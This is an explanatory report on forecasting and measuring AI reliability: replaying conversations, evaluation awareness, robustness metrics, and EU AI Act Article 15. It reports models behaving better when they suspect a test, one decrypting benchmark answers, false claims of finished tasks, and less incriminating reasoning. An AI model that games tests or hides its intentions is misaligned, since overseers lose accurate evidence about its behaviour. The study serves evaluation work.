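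The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the public version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right half the time. Its forecasts are therefore weak support for choosing between two similar models, but they are useful for learning which faults are common and which are rare.

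Outside assessors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When the researchers hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty-related faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For six faults related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecasts for the shop's refund agent would therefore need a better source than WildChat, most obviously the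 agent's own past requests.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. The results show which models misbehaved more on these old public chats, as judged by an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other companies to check the results against, so the comparison doesn't show how often each model misbehaves in use.

### When a model recognises a test

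Replaying real conversations has another advantage over tests that somebody has written. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results will be a poor forecast even when the tasks are well chosen. Let a be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. Then:

failure rate = a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

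Suppose the refund agent pays 10% of undeserved claims when it isn't suspicious and 1% when it is. If it is suspicious of 90% of the shop's test cases, it will fail 1.9% of them. If it is suspicious of only 5% of real requests, it will pay about 9.6% of undeserved claims in deployment, five times the forecast. The forecast would be accurate if the agent were equally suspicious in both settings, even though suspicion would still affect its behaviour.

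Williams and colleagues measured suspicion in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee the model. The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it exploits flaws in the grading. SWE-Bench is an ordinary programming test.

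| Source | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which differs from whether it mentions one unprompted while working. GPT-5.2 labelled every SWE-Bench task a test, often because of obvious signs such as a request for a file named "solution.py", but never mentioned an alignment test while solving one. The 26.80% figure for scheming tests comes largely from one test that supplied over half the samples. In most of the other scheming tests, fewer than 5% of the samples contained such a mention.

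Even with these reservations, the difference between the written tests and the replayed conversations is very large. However, the replay results come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference in style. The experiment doesn't measure whether that would make it suspicious.

Newer models appear to be increasingly aware that they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its own investigations found them more aware of their situation than its other recent models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the models' safety. When it examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in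 automated safety tests, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little idea of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. In the formula above, 43% describes how often suspicion matters, but a forecast also needs the failure rates with and without suspicion.

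An assessor can try to measure that difference by telling the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than anything in a well-made test.

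A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers, which would make it look better at searching than it is. An assessor therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every test result is too favourable by the same amount.

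### What replay misses

Past conversations contain only what people have already tried to do. If the shop starts selling gift vouchers, replaying last year's conversations will not show how the agent handles voucher requests. New tools, world events and the time of year can also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that changes in users' messages caused fairly small forecast errors from one GPT-5 model to the next, but they warn against assuming that this would hold after a large change in what a model can do. Very rare failures are also likely to be missing from past conversations, so a developer has to estimate them by extrapolation or a targeted search.

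The graders can also miss faults. Several of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour depend on the model's intentions, which the grader looks for in the chain of thought. If a model stops writing down its intentions, its measured rate of misbehaviour will fall both in the simulation and after release. The forecast would then look accurate even though both figures were wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the problem is not only theoretical. It would help to have people check a sample of replies against independent evidence, such as the record of the tools used.

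Replay also stops after one reply. In a real conversation, a poor answer may confuse the user, whose next message then leads the model to make more mistakes, or the user may notice the mistake and correct it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts. Their measure, the share of faulty replies, also doesn't depend on what the user does afterwards.

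### Medical advice with and without users

For some products, what matters most is what users do after using them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) studied this with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Each participant had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they chose. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

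| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than those without one. A forecast of how often participants would identify conditions, based on the models' own answers, would have been wrong by a factor of almost three, even though the models, scenarios and correct answers were the same. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the participants who used the models were worse at the task to begin with.

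Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always take up the right suggestion when the model made it. Bean and colleagues also had simulated patients talk to the models, but the results didn't predict how real people would do. Replaying real users' messages would capture some of the effect of missing details, because those messages leave details out too, but it can't show whether users would take up the model's suggestions, because no user reads the new replies.

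The three models are now old, and a newer one might respond with better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios instead of seeking help for themselves. A developer of a medical assistant could repeat the comparison with a few hundred people before release, recording both the model's responses and what each person decides to do.

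## Combining several metrics in a deployment decision

A company deciding whether to deploy a system may have its accuracy, its losses under several shifts, a calibration error, the results of some attacks and a forecast of its failure rate. These results often conflict. Merging them into one score would lose little if systems that did well on one usually did well on the rest. In 2023, Corso and colleagues tested whether this is true of image classifiers.

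### Five scores for 521 models

The study covers three tasks from *WILDS*: identifying 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, recognising 62 kinds of land use in satellite images, and finding tumours in the Dutch tissue slides. The researchers used 234 models published by earlier teams and trained another 287. They gave each model five scores, where higher is better.

| Property | Score |
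|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | share of answers that are right |
| Robustness to shift | shifted accuracy ÷ standard accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and one artificial one |
| Robustness to attack | accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 3 of its 255 steps ÷ standard accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 − (average ECE on standard and shifted data ÷ 0.5) |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | average AUC of four detectors |

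The overall score, which they call holistic reliability, is the average of the five with equal weights.

Two scores can rise together only because a training method raises both. To remove this effect, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average scores from those of its models. If the models in one group averaged 0.90 for calibration, a model with 0.93 counted as +0.03. They then pooled the groups and computed R² for each pair of scores. Most values were below 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation weaker than 0.45.

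There were a few exceptions. Models that kept more of their accuracy under shift also tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks, a pattern that came mainly from models adapted from large pre-trained ones. Models with higher standard accuracy tended to be slightly less robust to attack. The detection score was related to several other scores for satellite images, and standard accuracy was related to calibration for tissue slides.

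The formulas may explain part of this. The calibration score includes shifted data, so a model that loses accuracy on that data without becoming less confident loses points on two scores. The attack score is accuracy under attack divided by standard accuracy, so a model with higher standard accuracy scores lower unless its accuracy under attack rises in proportion.

Dividing shifted accuracy by standard accuracy can also hide how the two are related, which matters to a buyer. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under shift and another's falls from 80% to 60%. Both score 0.75 for robustness to shift, so the score doesn't vary with standard accuracy, but the second model is still 15 points more accurate after the shift. On the wildlife and satellite tasks, shifted accuracy rose with standard accuracy. The low R² values are therefore no reason to ignore standard accuracy when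 choosing a model.

### Methods that raised one score or several

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, was the only method that consistently made models much more robust to attack. On the wildlife photographs, it lowered standard accuracy and robustness to shift. Temperature scaling nearly always improved calibration and left the other scores essentially unchanged. Methods that use information about groups in the training data to make models more robust to shift did not do so consistently, though they seemed to improve calibration.

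Combining the outputs of up to five models in an ensemble improved every score except detection. The best ensemble's overall score was 0.12 higher, on average over the three tasks, than the best ordinary model's. Adapting a large pre-trained model gained about 0.08, as did data augmentation, which adds edited copies of the training images. These figures compare the best model in each group, so a method with more models had more chances to produce a high score.

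CSET's summary reports no clear improvement in calibration or detection from data augmentation, but the paper reports that the best augmented models gained most in calibration. The summary may be describing typical models instead of the best ones, but a reader of only one document would misjudge how far the evidence agrees.

CSET infers from the weak correlations that unmeasured properties, including performance in real use, might not improve when the measured ones do. Corso and colleagues relate the same finding to underspecification. CSET's warning is sensible, but five scores on three image tasks can't establish how a sixth property behaves. For example, accuracy at a new hospital is probably much more closely related to accuracy at other outside hospitals than to robustness to attack. The researchers also caution that the correlations might differ for models that score higher or lower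 than theirs.

A buyer who learns that a supplier's robustness score has gone up should also ask what the supplier changed. Better calibration from temperature scaling is no evidence of any other improvement, but an ensemble that improves calibration probably improves accuracy too, because ensembles tended to improve both.

For language models, the closest equivalent is the Princeton study of agents, in which the most accurate agent on GAIA had the least informative confidence scores. The study covered only 15 agents, so a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. That sample is too small to establish which of the study's twelve metrics are independent.

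### What an average conceals

Suppose an uneven system scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90 on the five properties, in the order of the table above, and an even system scores 0.77 on all of them. Both have an overall score of 0.77, but converting the scores back into accuracies and errors shows how different the systems are.

| | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 95% | 77% |
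| Average accuracy under shift | 86% | 59% |
| Accuracy under attack | 19% | 59% |
| Average calibration error | 0.05 | 0.115 |

A hospital should choose the uneven system to read its own slides, since nobody is trying to falsify them. The even system may be better for a website that filters banned images, because people keep altering the images until one gets through.

The average also treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable on every score. In standard accuracy, a gain of 0.1 means ten more right answers in every hundred, while in the calibration score it means the ECE falls by 0.05, which doesn't help a user who never looks at the confidence scores.

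A useless classifier can score higher than both systems. Suppose half the patches in every test contain tumour, and a program always answers "tumour" with 50% confidence. Its standard accuracy is 0.5. No shift or attack changes its answers, so it scores 1 for both kinds of robustness. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it also scores 1 for calibration. Its constant confidence can't separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so its detection score is 0.5. Its overall score, the mean of these five, is 0.80.

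Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses detail and recommend choosing weights to suit the application, though they use equal weights throughout. Different weights would lower the useless classifier's score, but a high score on one property could still make up for a disastrous one on another.

### Minimum levels and expected costs

An assessor can prevent this by setting a minimum for each property. A minimum of 0.5 rejects the uneven system because of its attack score, and a minimum accuracy above 0.5 also rejects the useless classifier. But minimums can reject adequate systems by chance. A system with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

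Weighting by cost takes account of how often each condition occurs and how much harm an error does:

expected cost = sum over conditions of (number of cases × error rate × cost per error)

Suppose the uneven and even systems are refund agents, and 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests are attempts to trick the agent. The uneven agent makes 495 errors on ordinary requests and 81 on tricks, for a total of 576. The even agent makes 2,277 errors on ordinary requests and 41 on tricks, for a total of 2,318. At $50 per error, the uneven agent's errors cost $28,800 a month and the even agent's cost about $116,000. The even agent would be cheaper only if a successful trick cost more than about $2,200, or if tricks made up more than 31% of requests.

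This calculation is weak because it relies on an estimate of the number of tricks, which can jump once a method spreads. Each customer who uses the method may also claim a larger refund than the last. It makes sense to set minimum scores for failures that are unacceptable at any likely price, and for those whose frequency depends on people trying to cause them. Expected cost can then decide between the systems that pass. The plain average is hard to justify at either stage.

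### Training towards a metric

A robustness score helps to predict failures as long as the abilities that produce a good score also prevent failures in use. Once developers train towards the score, they may raise it without improving those abilities. With a composite score, they can work on whichever part is easiest to improve. If temperature scaling cuts a model's calibration error from 0.15 to 0.05, its calibration score rises by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.04, even though the model gives the same answers.

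Suppose the shop tests every new version of its agent on the same 200 misspelt requests and sends the failures to the supplier, who adds them to the training data. Accuracy on the 200 rises from 88% to 99%, but accuracy on misspelt requests the agent has never seen might rise only from 88% to 89%. The test score was a fair estimate of accuracy on unseen misspelt requests before this training, but it would now be ten points too high.

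This problem is severe for defences against attack. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI governance, finds that defences optimised for fixed attack settings often do worse against unseen attacks or attackers who adapt. The language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are an example.

Choosing the best-scoring version has a similar but milder effect, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions whose real accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test's random error has the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 2.6 points above the mean of the 20, but its real accuracy will be only about 1.3 points above the mean.

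The shop can protect its test by hiding the requests from the supplier and writing new ones for each release. It can also run the old set alongside the new one, because a widening gap between the two scores is a sign that the supplier has trained towards the old set. For attacks, Jiang and colleagues recommend having testers adapt to the system's defences before release, then monitoring how often attacks succeed once the system is in use.

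### Where required failure rates come from

None of these methods determines what level of performance is acceptable. Corso and colleagues set no thresholds because that level depends on the setting. They note that in aviation the required failure rate can be as low as one in a billion per hour. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testing alone could support a claim of meeting that rate only after three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years.

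Aircraft engineers rely on design and analysis as well as testing. If a component and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor backup because the two tend to fail together.

Some medical settings accept much higher failure rates than aviation would, because the alternative is also risky. The mammogram classifier's threshold allowed it to miss up to a fifth of the cancers at its home hospital. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers the radiologists would miss without the classifier and what happens to the women it flags.

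The shop can work out its threshold in a similar way. Suppose an employee costs $5 per request and gets 1% of requests wrong, and each wrong decision costs $50. The average cost of a request is then $5.50. An agent that costs almost nothing to run would match this with an error rate of 11%. The shop may still want a stricter limit, because customers resent wrong refusals. If it is willing to lose $15,000 a month on 10,000 requests, the limit is 300 wrong decisions, or 3%.

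The limit also depends on the system around the agent. If separate software stops nine out of ten wrong payments, the agent can attempt ten times as many wrong payments for the same loss. Corso and colleagues suggest that researchers build complete systems around imperfect models for realistic problems, and use them to work out how reliable each model has to be. This could also give regulators numbers they don't have now.

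### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups, among other measures, to achieve this. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

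Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and names no metric. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this doesn't mention robustness. A hospital could therefore be told that a system's standard accuracy is 93% without learning how well it performs on another make of scanner. It is also unclear how "appropriate" fits with "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

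These requirements do not yet apply. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for that article.

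The European Commission's *AI Act* includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit among its high-risk uses. A tumour classifier sold as a medical device is probably also high-risk and would come under the later date, while a refund agent for an online shop probably isn't high-risk.

The law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and the rest were still in development.

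Robustness is among the subjects furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that work on separate standards for robustness and accuracy began only on August 4, 2026. An earlier draft combined the two subjects as Part 2 of the series. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency, as does StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The standards bodies therefore appear to have split the draft and reassigned its number.

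Related drafts are further along. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* records that a European draft on AI cybersecurity went out for formal comment in May 2026. ISO, the international standards organisation, has a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, though an international standard doesn't by itself bring the presumption of compliance. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more openness in how the standards are made.

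CSET advised the drafters to start from the kinds of reliability that matter for each use, rather than look for a single test of reliability. That is hard for a standard that covers every sector. A general standard could still require providers to state their test conditions, define failure and report each result separately, and leave the limits to standards for particular products. If the general standard set one score with one pass mark, every provider in Europe would have a reason to train towards that score.

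### A profile for the refund agent

Without waiting for a standard, the shop can put its evidence on one page, along with the operating conditions and the definition of failure that Pan and colleagues require. The figures below are invented.

- System: version 3 of the refund agent, with its model, instructions, tools and returns policy fixed as of the test date.
- Conditions: 10,000 requests a month, nine tenths in English and the rest in Spanish, including some from people who want money they aren't owed.
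- Failure: a wrong payment, a wrong refusal, or any access to another customer's records. Passing a request to staff is not a failure, but it costs $5.

The third column gives the worst value that is still plausible at 95% confidence. The shop set its limits before running the tests and compares them with this column, so a system is unlikely to pass a small test by luck.

| Test | Result | Worst plausible value | Limit | Passed |
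|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, English | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) | 2.8% | 3% | Yes |
| Wrong decisions, Spanish | 60 of 400 (15%) | 18% | 3% | No |
| Wrong decisions, English with slang and typing errors | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 3.9% | 5% | Yes |
| Wrong payments when order records are missing | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1% | Yes |
| Wrong payments on undeserved claims that use a trick | 72 of 200 (36%) | 42% | 5% | No |
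| Access to another customer's records, ordinary requests | 0 of 1,600 | 0.2% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Confidence, English (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.5 | at least 0.8 | No |

The shop would not have found any of the three failures from the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests, which is 96.7% when weighted by language. Each failure calls for a different response. Staff should handle the Spanish requests, because the agent decides 15% of them wrongly, and at that rate it costs $7.50 per request, compared with $5.50 for a person. The weak confidence scores don't rule out using the agent, but the shop can't rely on them to choose which requests to pass to staff.

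Because of the tricks, the shop can't use this version with free access to payments. Pan and colleagues advise restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted account, with separate controls the agent can't waive. The shop adds a program that blocks any refund the order record doesn't support and accepts a manager's approval only if the manager entered it. This changes the system, so the shop repeats the affected tests, and its testers also try to get around the new program. Suppose they succeed in 2 of 200 attempts, for a worst plausible value of about 3.1%, and the results for ordinary English requests stay the same.

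On this evidence, the shop can let the agent decide English requests. It should expect about 180 wrong decisions among 9,000 requests a month, and at worst about 250. These errors would cost $9,000 to $12,600, while staff would cost $49,500 for the same work.

If the shop changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the returns policy, the approval lapses until the shop has repeated the tests that the change could affect. While the approval is in force, staff check 400 randomly chosen decisions a month. If 20 or more are wrong, staff take over the refunds until the shop has found the cause, because an agent exactly at the 3% limit would get that many wrong only about one month in 50.
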